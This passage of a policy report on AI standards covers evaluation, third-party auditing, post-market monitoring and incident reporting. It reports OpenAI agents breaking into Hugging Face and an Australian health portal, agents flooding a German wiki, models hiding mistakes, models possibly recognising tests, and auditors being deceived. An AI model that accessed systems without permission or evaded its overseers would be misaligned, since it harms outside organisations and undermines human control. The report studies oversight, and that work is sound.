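Many of the differences between laboratories came from choices that a standard can easily regulate. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), describes a 2025 workshop whose participants named test environments, data requirements and reproducibility as priorities for international work. Bisconti and Galisai propose that the first laboratory fix the software versions and random settings for a baseline, then vary the wording and hardware in controlled ways and report how much the results change. The developer would supply the test environment as a package so that a second laboratory could rerun the tests.

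A standard could already require this, along with OpenAI's six disclosures and a margin of error. It could also require testers to state what population their cases represent, treat rephrased prompts as related, and report the grader's error rate in each language. For B's discharge letters, these rules would give hospitals a usable result, because letters are plentiful and a wrong dose is easy to recognise.

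Nobody can reliably tell whether a model has recognised that it is being tested if it doesn't write this in its reasoning. Testers also don't know how much computing power is enough when a model's score is still rising as they add more, or whether cheaper tests can replace expensive ones. Kaur thinks the most important open question is how much evidence adaptive attacks can provide about very rare harms.

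Until researchers solve these problems, a standard shouldn't let a company rely on a clean test result alone to show that its model won't help someone build a biological weapon. Such a result mostly shows that one team, with the time and tools it had, failed to get that help. The company should also have to show what would protect the public if a better-equipped team succeeded.

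## Who audits and certifies AI companies, and what keeps auditors honest?

Whether an assessor finds a product's faults depends on what it can see and on what it gains or loses by reporting them. Company B knows its discharge-letter tool better than any outsider. It can look up every complaint and repeat a test overnight, but it loses sales if it reports that the tool fails. A hospital that buys the tool has more reason to look for mistakes and can test it on its own letters. But the hospital can't see company A's training data, and if it keeps its results to itself, the next hospital has to pay for the same test. An independent assessor could do the work once for all the hospitals, but it needs B's cooperation and usually depends on B's fees for its income.

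The EU's AI Act lets providers of most high-risk systems assess those systems themselves. B could assess its intake assistant for emergency departments this way, unless the assistant also counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

### Self-certifying an emotion detector

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried self-assessment on software that reads emotions from faces. The software came from an art installation that films viewers with a webcam and changes the plot of a film according to their expressions. The researchers used a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. For each criterion, the assessor collects documents and test results and argues that the system meets it.

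In an earlier attempt, the researchers found faults but could only record them, because nobody was developing the original software any more. This time they rebuilt the model so that they could change it. The old data had too little information about people's race and age to check whether the model worked equally well for everyone, so they switched to data that had enough. Testing then revealed further problems, including inconsistent performance. After the researchers fixed these, the model was more accurate and met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

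Self-assessment therefore improved the product. But Autischer and colleagues examined only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, and ran out of time for others with similar risk. A company that chooses its own scope could leave out any part it expects to fail.

The result also didn't show that the system complied with the law. Fraunhofer finished the catalogue before the EU finished the AI Act, and the catalogue is not a harmonised standard. This matters especially for emotion recognition, because the Act lets providers of such systems assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Where neither exists, the provider must use a notified body, an outside assessor designated by an EU member state.

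### Accreditation across borders

ISO and IEC have written separate requirements for accreditation bodies and for each kind of assessor they accredit.

| Document | Whom it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | The national body that accredits B's certifier |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | A laboratory that counts dose errors in B's letters |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A certifier that confirms B's tool meets a performance standard |
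| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | A certifier that audits how A runs its organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems in particular | The same certifier, when it audits A against ISO/IEC 42001 |

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 in 2025 because a certifier that audits factories well may have no staff who understand how training data can bias a model. The standard covers what auditors have to know and how much time they should spend on an audit.

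Suppose a certifier in Singapore audits company A, and a hospital in Lisbon has never heard of the certifier. Accreditation bodies send teams to evaluate each other against ISO/IEC 17011, and those that pass sign an arrangement to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. If the bodies in Singapore and Portugal have both signed for this type of certificate, the hospital can rely on it without paying for another audit.

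The mutual recognition arrangement binds accreditation bodies, so a government can still refuse a foreign certificate unless a law or treaty requires it to accept one. Under the AI Act, an assessor from outside the EU can act as a notified body only if the EU has an agreement with its country. Accreditation also can't make up for an immature test method. It would not have removed the differences between the results of the three government institutes that tested Llama on the same maths problems.

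### WHO's three audits

WHO's 2024 guidance describes three audits, of the provider's governance, of the model and of the application.

A governance audit examines how a company makes decisions. The auditor needs incident reports, records of who approved each release, and interviews with staff. A policy that allows the safety team to stop a release is weak evidence by itself, and a record of a release the team stopped is much stronger.

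A model audit examines what a developer's model can do and how it fails, before anyone builds a product on it. The auditor needs access to the model, preferably including a version without safeguards, and to the developer's test results and information about the training data.

An application audit examines a finished product where people use it. For B's tool in Lisbon, the auditor needs the letters, the prescriptions behind them, error rates by language, and a log of doctors' corrections.

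The three auditors also need to share their findings. If A replaces its model without warning B, the application auditor may notice only after the letters have changed. The governance auditor could have found the missing notification procedure months earlier.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for auditing the leading developers. Some of its nearly 50 contributors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions.

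One proposal is for auditors to assess the whole company, because an audit can be right about one model and still mislead people about the company's risks. A company might run a more powerful version internally with fewer restrictions, or relax a filter the week after the audit. It might also protect its public product well but leave its training servers exposed.

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost figures are loose estimates.

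| Level | Length and cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use, interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and secret training runs |
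| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models' parameters, training data, and any relevant employee, process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, and short-notice inspections by several teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

At the lowest level, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them. A typical conclusion would be that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the next level, they repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they received is the one customers use. Both levels can catch carelessness, but a company determined to deceive its auditors would probably succeed. The two higher levels address such deception.

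Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought these might become possible during 2027 if investment began soon.

### Keeping trade secrets

Deeper access for auditors makes leaks more damaging. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. An auditor that holds the secrets of several rival developers would be an even more attractive target.

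The proposal borrows several safeguards from other industries. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops that it supplies. Only part of the audit team needs to see the most sensitive material, and those members do so under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies planning a merger already use "clean teams", whose members may see a rival's confidential data but take no part in decisions where they could misuse it.

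Auditors also have secrets to protect, mainly their test questions. A secure computing environment can let the auditor test the model without copying it and prevent the company from reading the questions. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried such a system, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

A company could also use confidentiality as an excuse to hide bad news. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to do as financial auditors do and draw adverse conclusions if the company refuses access without a good reason.

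### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access so that METR could find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the question from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the material Anthropic shared included training metrics, figures on computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

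METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scores on a composite benchmark had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

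Readers can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of what it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

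In November, a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White said the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, but broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

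METR's access showed it details that the public could not see. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of that report, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

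*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. During the assessment, one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR has still criticised Anthropic despite these ties. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. But outsiders can't tell whether the ties softened any of METR's judgements.

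Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, which is harder to answer. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. A company can use access to put pressure on an auditor even when it pays no fee.

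The word "audit" may overstate what these checks can do, since an auditor normally checks a claim against an agreed criterion. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued in a personal capacity that companies don't yet make standardised claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly verify (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). She thinks evidence about the risks has to be open before anyone can develop good standards. Brundage and colleagues accept more secrecy, because some details could help attackers or competitors. METR's assessment gives Cotra's view some support, because other researchers can't improve on METR's method or show that it was wrong if they can't see the missing measures.

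### Honest reports in Gujarat

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting plants had to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe testing a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. A randomly chosen half kept the old rules. The rest got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated a sample of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year more accurate auditors earned more.

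Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement came from their incentives rather than from choosing better auditors. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

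The experiment made all its changes at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. But it is strong evidence against relying on an auditor's reputation alone. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* points out that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's books, which should make other auditors careful. But the risk of collapse did not stop Andersen from approving them. Enron paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit services.

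### Hidden silicone in France

An honest auditor can still fail if the company controls what it sees. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system in 1997 and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming, and its staff hid the evidence. The French regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually frequent ruptures. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

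TÜV Rheinland had checked PIP's paperwork and procedures but had not tested its implants. A patient argued in court that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved gel. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on signs of a problem. The EU has since required unannounced audits of makers of such devices at least once every five years, with tests of product samples.

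### Which remedies suit AI?

The closest equivalent of PIP's invoices is a record of computing power. If A had access to enough chips for 10²⁶ operations in a year, but the training runs and services it disclosed account for only 6 × 10²⁵, the auditor should ask what the other 40% was for. This accounting is technically difficult, and auditors at the lower assurance levels would largely have to trust A's figures. They can more easily open an ordinary customer account and compare the public model's answers with those of the copy A supplied, which is the equivalent of taking an implant off the shelf.

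Central payment would also be fairly easy to copy, because a regulator could charge developers a levy and pay the auditors from it. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to companies paying their own auditors. But METR took no fee, so a levy alone would not have protected it. The law would also have to give auditors a right of access that a company can't withdraw when it finds their questions uncomfortable.

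Assigning auditors at random suits Gujarat's plants better than frontier AI companies. Gujarat had hundreds of similar plants that needed similar measurements, so one auditor could replace another. Frontier AI has only a few developers and perhaps a few qualified auditors, so a random draw would often produce the same pairs. A regulator could instead appoint the auditors and rotate them every few years, although each new team would need time to learn the company's systems, and more people would see its secrets.

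A second team could easily recheck B's discharge letters, because a dose is right or wrong. A's biological tests have no agreed limit, so two honest teams might disagree about whether the same result is acceptable. Paying auditors for accuracy could then reward them for guessing what the other team will conclude.

### State laws and scarce auditors

Demand for audits is growing. Anthropic reports in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Three American states also passed laws on audits in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised on some of the bills.

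Illinois requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on access, record-keeping and publication. California passed two laws. One requires a state agency to convene working groups to write standards for auditors, and the other creates a public register and bars anyone who isn't on it from conducting or offering an AI audit. Virginia told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, and its recommendation could lead to a bill in early 2027.

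A register makes it possible to ban a bad auditor, but it doesn't show that the others are competent unless the state examines them. An annual audit also has the same conflict of interest as the audits in Gujarat if the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could set standards and revoke accreditation, modelled on the American board that inspects the auditors of public companies. The developers' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would also certify auditors, but the companies under audit would then help decide who may audit them.

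About 30 full-time auditors could assess each of the twelve companies with published safety policies four times a year, if each assessment took as much work as METR's, which took about 27 person-weeks (2.5 people for eleven weeks). But the auditors would need to understand the newest training methods, and many people who understand them own shares in an AI company. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other specialists take part if they disclose their shares. Recent employees could also contribute on narrow technical questions without leading an audit.

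Having few clients can also make an auditor too dependent on each one. Rules for financial auditors often set the limit at 10% or 15% of the audit firm's fees. An AI auditor with six clients paying equal fees would get about 17% from each. It could reduce that share by also auditing companies like B. Hospitals would then get more of the checks they need, but the auditor would have less time for the frontier developers.

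## How is conformity checked once a model is in use?

An auditor who tests company B's discharge-letter tool in March can't tell a hospital how the tool will behave in October. By then company A may have replaced the underlying model, B may have connected the tool to the hospital's pharmacy, and doctors may be using it for referral letters, a use nobody tested.

Checks before release also miss what happens when developers use models internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an internal test, and an unreleased OpenAI model carried out much of the break-in. California's SB 53 gives the state limited information about such risks by requiring large developers to regularly send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

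### From the log to a withdrawal

Post-market monitoring starts with records. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect data on performance after sale and to keep automatic logs for at least six months. A standard could require the same for B's letter tool, whether or not the law treats it as high-risk. For each letter, the log must include the model version, the draft and the doctor's corrections, because the final letter alone would not show the mistakes that the doctor caught.

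B then needs a rule for how many corrections should prompt an investigation. Suppose a group of hospitals produces 5,000 letters a week. At the highest error rate the standard allows, 0.1%, B should expect five wrong doses a week on average, with more in some weeks by chance. If the errors are independent and B investigates whenever it counts 12 or more in a week, it will have a false alarm about once in three and a half years. If an update doubles the error rate, each week has about a 30% chance of reaching 12, so B will notice after a little over three weeks on average.

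Complaints from patients, doctors and pharmacists can reveal mistakes that don't show up in the logs, as long as people know where to send them. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of security flaws within three business days, but that policy excludes problems with a model's behaviour, such as invented facts, which people have to report through other channels. A standard could require companies to have one address and one deadline for both kinds of report.

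Under the AI Act, B has to report only "serious incidents" to the authorities. These involve death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Suppose a patient goes to hospital with internal bleeding after taking ten times the right dose of a blood thinner. B would have to report this within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten if the patient died. It could send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

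B must tell the authorities before changing the tool in a way that could spoil a later investigation of the cause. But if A runs the model on its own servers, A may already have retired the version that wrote the letter. B's contract should therefore require A to keep old versions available for a while.

Once B knows the cause, it can go back to an earlier version or switch the tool off. Either takes minutes, unlike recalling a hip implant, but if the tool is off, the hospitals need staff who can still write the letters themselves. B also has to search its logs for other letters with wrong doses, because withdrawing the tool does not correct those that patients have already taken home.

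### Mistakes that nobody reports

Regulators have long monitored medical products in use. American makers of medical devices generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their product may have caused, and five working days if they must act quickly to prevent serious harm to others. Drug regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects.

Most side effects never reach the regulator. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Doctors are busy and often can't tell whether the drug or the illness caused a symptom. Under-reporting may be worse for AI, since a wrong dose in a letter looks like an ordinary typing error and the patient may not know that software wrote it.

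Under-reporting also delays the alarm. Suppose doctors record only one in five of the wrong doses they correct. B then expects one report a week instead of five, and has to set its alarm at five reports a week to keep false alarms similarly rare. If the error rate doubles, B takes about 19 weeks on average to notice. By then the tool has written about 190 wrong doses, compared with about 33 under full reporting.

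Report counts are also a poor way to compare products, because a hospital that encourages staff to report mistakes will seem more dangerous than one that doesn't. B can avoid much of this problem by having ordinary software compare every dose with the prescription. Clinicians could read a random sample of letters each week to find mistakes that software can't detect, such as misleading explanations.

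Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A similar rule could encourage AI companies to report small failures, though it would have to exclude deliberate violations.

### Changes that need a new assessment

The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The FDA lets makers of AI devices submit a plan of future changes and the tests that each must pass. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

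A standard for discharge letters could make these rules more specific. The responses below are illustrative.

| Change to B's tool | Response |
|---|---|
| New layout for the printed letter | Record the change |
| New version of A's model | Repeat an agreed test on 10,000 letters |
| Letters in another language | Test the tool on letters in that language |
| Permission to send prescriptions to the pharmacy | Full reassessment, even if the test scores stay the same |

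Suppose A releases a new version of its model, and B runs the approved version and the new one on the same 10,000 letters. Both get the dose wrong in the same letter. They disagree on nine others, where the new version is wrong in eight and the approved version in one. The new version has made nine mistakes, so its measured error rate is 0.09%, which is still within the limit.

But if the two versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. The chance that at least eight of the nine would go against the new version is 10/512, or about 2%, so the new version is probably worse. The standard could require a full reassessment whenever this chance is below 5%. B should compare each new version with the one the assessor originally approved, not with the previous update.

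The pharmacy connection needs a different rule. A doctor who reads a draft prescription may catch a wrong dose, but if the tool can send the prescription directly, the same error rate will harm more patients. A standard should therefore treat a new ability to act as a substantial change.

### Who knew, and who reported?

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI later said in a technical report that the July intrusion arose during routine tests of its models' cyber abilities, and that an unreleased research model was responsible for much of the activity. OpenAI had earlier warnings, including unexpected behaviour by its agents in May and an outage on an internal system in early July. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment* noted that the company accepted that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

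Hugging Face was the first to tell the public that it had been breached. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its models had caused the breach (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). By 30 July, OpenAI had disclosed that the models had also accessed four other services (Abdullahi, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, 2026).

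SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives them in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California concluded that the hack did not meet the law's threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, might have covered the hack because it would have required reports within 72 hours of some failures of control that raised the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody was hurt. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

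A company can still face legal action over an incident it had no duty to report. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued the company in November, arguing that its lack of safeguards had led to a hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

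The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets stricter deadlines. Once a company becomes aware of an incident, it has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so OpenAI could argue that the five-day deadline did not apply to an unreleased model. The reports also go to the authorities, not the public, so outsiders can't easily check whether a company sent one.

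The Australian case took much longer to come out. An OpenAI agent working on a health research task gained access to non-public data behind a Medicare statistics portal. Officials dated this to June, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), but ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, at least 54 days after the event, in an email to a department's generic address.

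Australian security agencies had not noticed the intrusion. Ministers were not confident they understood what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI 12 days after the email. Albanese then made the case public, and the government closed the portal and opened an inquiry. OpenAI said it had notified officials after discovering the activity and had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records (Compton, 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*). It is unclear when OpenAI discovered the intrusion, so the delay may reflect poor monitoring, slow reporting or both.

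Australia had no rule that required AI developers to report such an event. Its data-breach law covers personal information, which the agent had not accessed. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. But such a rule might not have covered this case, because the deputy prime minister described the data as "not particularly sensitive".

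In a third incident, which involved no reported break-in, OpenAI agents filled a long-dormant German wiki for software developers with roughly 17,000 posts. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed this on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks.

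| Incident | Who told the public first | Delay | Reporting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | OpenAI identified its models as the cause the following week | Below California's threshold; disputable under the EU Code |
| Australian portal, June or July | Australia's prime minister | At least 54 days before OpenAI told the government | None specific to AI |
| German wiki | Outside researchers | Weeks after OpenAI's leadership knew, according to Reuters | No clear category in the EU Code |

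Nobody died or suffered a reported injury in these incidents, so a reporting threshold based on physical harm would exclude them all. But they showed that OpenAI's controls had failed, which regulators need to know before a similar failure hurts someone. A standard could require a report whenever a model enters another organisation's system without permission, or evades its developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke this. This might produce many trivial reports, so companies could report immediately only the cases that affect outsiders and summarise minor internal ones monthly.

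### OpenAI's disclosure deadlines

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six more incidents. "Misalignment" here means a model acting against its developer's intentions, for example by hiding mistakes or uploading files to public websites without asking the user.

Any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected safety incident, which safety and alignment teams then put on one of three tracks (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI publishes cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, which generally involve complex cases with third parties, take longer. If managers decide against disclosure, employees who disagree can take the matter to senior leadership.

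The framework applies to incidents like the wiki posts, which existing laws don't cover, and OpenAI intends to favour disclosure even when it doesn't know how significant a case is. But OpenAI chooses which track a case follows, and nobody outside the company can punish it for choosing the slowest. Hugging Face and the Australian government were third parties, so their cases might have had no fixed deadline, although OpenAI says it may issue an early notice before an investigation ends.

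It is reasonable to delay some public reports, because an account of an unrepaired weakness could help other attackers. A standard could set a short deadline, such as 72 hours, for privately telling the affected organisation and the regulator, and a later one for telling the public. EU data protection law already gives companies 72 hours to notify regulators of most breaches of personal data.

OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators. Those criteria would need to define when a company "becomes aware" of an incident. If the time limit starts only after an investigation confirms the cause, a company can gain time by investigating slowly.

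### The US-China channel

An AI agent that crosses a border could cause a diplomatic crisis if the victim's government mistakes its actions for a deliberate attack. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits. They planned the next talks for November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House statement uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese version uses "AI".

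Before the summit, economic officials had also discussed early warnings of potential threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). But the published statements don't define an incident, set a deadline or oblige either government to use the reporting channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

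A channel between governments is useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The channel also depends on good reporting rules within each country, because governments can't pass on a warning they haven't received. If a developer waits 54 days to tell the authorities, they can't warn other governments any sooner.

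### Models that nobody can recall

If a company finds a serious fault in a model that runs on its own servers, it can switch the model off for everyone. It can't do that with an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded the parameters can keep running them. When the company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, copies remained available elsewhere. A company also receives no logs from people who run its model on their own computers.

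The developer therefore has to carry out most of its duties before publication. A should test the model on the assumption that users will remove its safeguards. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish showed that they could undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A could first offer the model through its own servers for a few months, so that it can still withdraw the model, and publish the parameters only if no serious problems appear. After publication, A could still investigate reports, publish warnings and offer corrected versions.

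Hosts such as Hugging Face can remove a dangerous version of an open model, label older versions and warn registered users who downloaded them. Cloud companies that run open models for customers can also stop a model from running, because they control the computers. These measures would reach many ordinary businesses, but they won't reach someone who has a private copy and ignores the warnings.

A hospital that runs an open model on its own servers has the logs, so it should monitor errors and report incidents itself. Unlike a customer of a closed model, the hospital can also be sure that the model won't change without its knowledge and that an investigator can rerun the exact version years after a mistake.

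Responsibility becomes harder to assign when someone modifies the model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. The Llama experiment used a tiny fraction of that threshold. A standard should therefore also make people who publish modified models responsible for their changes, particularly if they deliberately remove safeguards.

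### Employees as a source of evidence

Outsiders can notice when a company fails to publish a document. In September the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released new models without risk assessments it had committed to publishing, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Outsiders have much more trouble discovering an incident inside the company. Researchers had found the wiki posts, but the claim that OpenAI had known about them came from two anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters.

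In other industries, employees have exposed wrongdoing that official checks missed. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. In 2015 a former employee of Theranos, a blood-testing company, wrote to a federal regulator about its laboratory. Inspectors found serious faults, and Theranos later voided two years of results from its own testing machines.

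SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities, but it protects only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. This leaves out most engineers and contractors. Someone who reported the wiki posts might also have struggled to show that the posts posed a catastrophic danger. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

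The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and lets them report directly to a public authority. The AI Office also accepts anonymous reports online.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. Companies have good reason to protect trade secrets and users' data, but employees may read a broad ban on disclosure as covering regulators too. A standard could require companies to state, next to any such ban, that employees may take safety concerns to the authorities without permission.

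A regulator shouldn't treat an employee's report as proof, because employees can be mistaken or hold a grudge. But a report that includes the date of an incident and the name of the model lets the regulator ask for the right logs straight away.

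## How can countries that cannot test models themselves be protected?

A regulator that asks a company for the right logs still needs staff who can interpret them. WHO says regulators in low- and middle-income countries are already overwhelmed by their work on medicines. These countries could adopt standards from elsewhere, but WHO warns that if only rich countries and large technology companies shape the rules, models could be "potentially dangerous or ineffective" in the places that might benefit most.

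### Advice for the wrong health system

Most of the medical research that models learn from comes from high-income countries, so their answers tend to depend on the care available there. AuntMinnie's *WHO*, a news report on the guidance, gives an example from it in which a health ministry in a poor country asks a model to summarise how to treat a disease, and the model describes an approach that suits only rich countries.

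Suppose a nurse in northern Nigeria asks a model about a child with a fever. If the model learned mostly from American texts, it might suggest a viral infection and a blood test that the clinic can't run. If it considers malaria, it might recommend chloroquine, which American doctors can still use for infections caught in a few places, such as Haiti. Nigerian guidelines prohibit chloroquine for the most dangerous type of malaria because the parasite in Nigeria has become resistant.

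A model can also be equally accurate in two countries but do far more harm in one. Suppose it misses 10% of malaria cases. If one in 1,000 feverish patients at a British clinic has malaria, the model misses one case for every 10,000 patients. In a district where 30% of feverish patients have malaria, it misses 300 for every 10,000.

Mistakes of this kind occur, but they may be rare in well-designed products. Agweyu and colleagues found in their safety review of Penda's tool in Kenya that it had flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude. But they judged only 7 of 1,469 responses unsuited to the patient's circumstances or the available resources. Penda's clinics are urban, but a remote clinic with fewer drugs might see more such errors.

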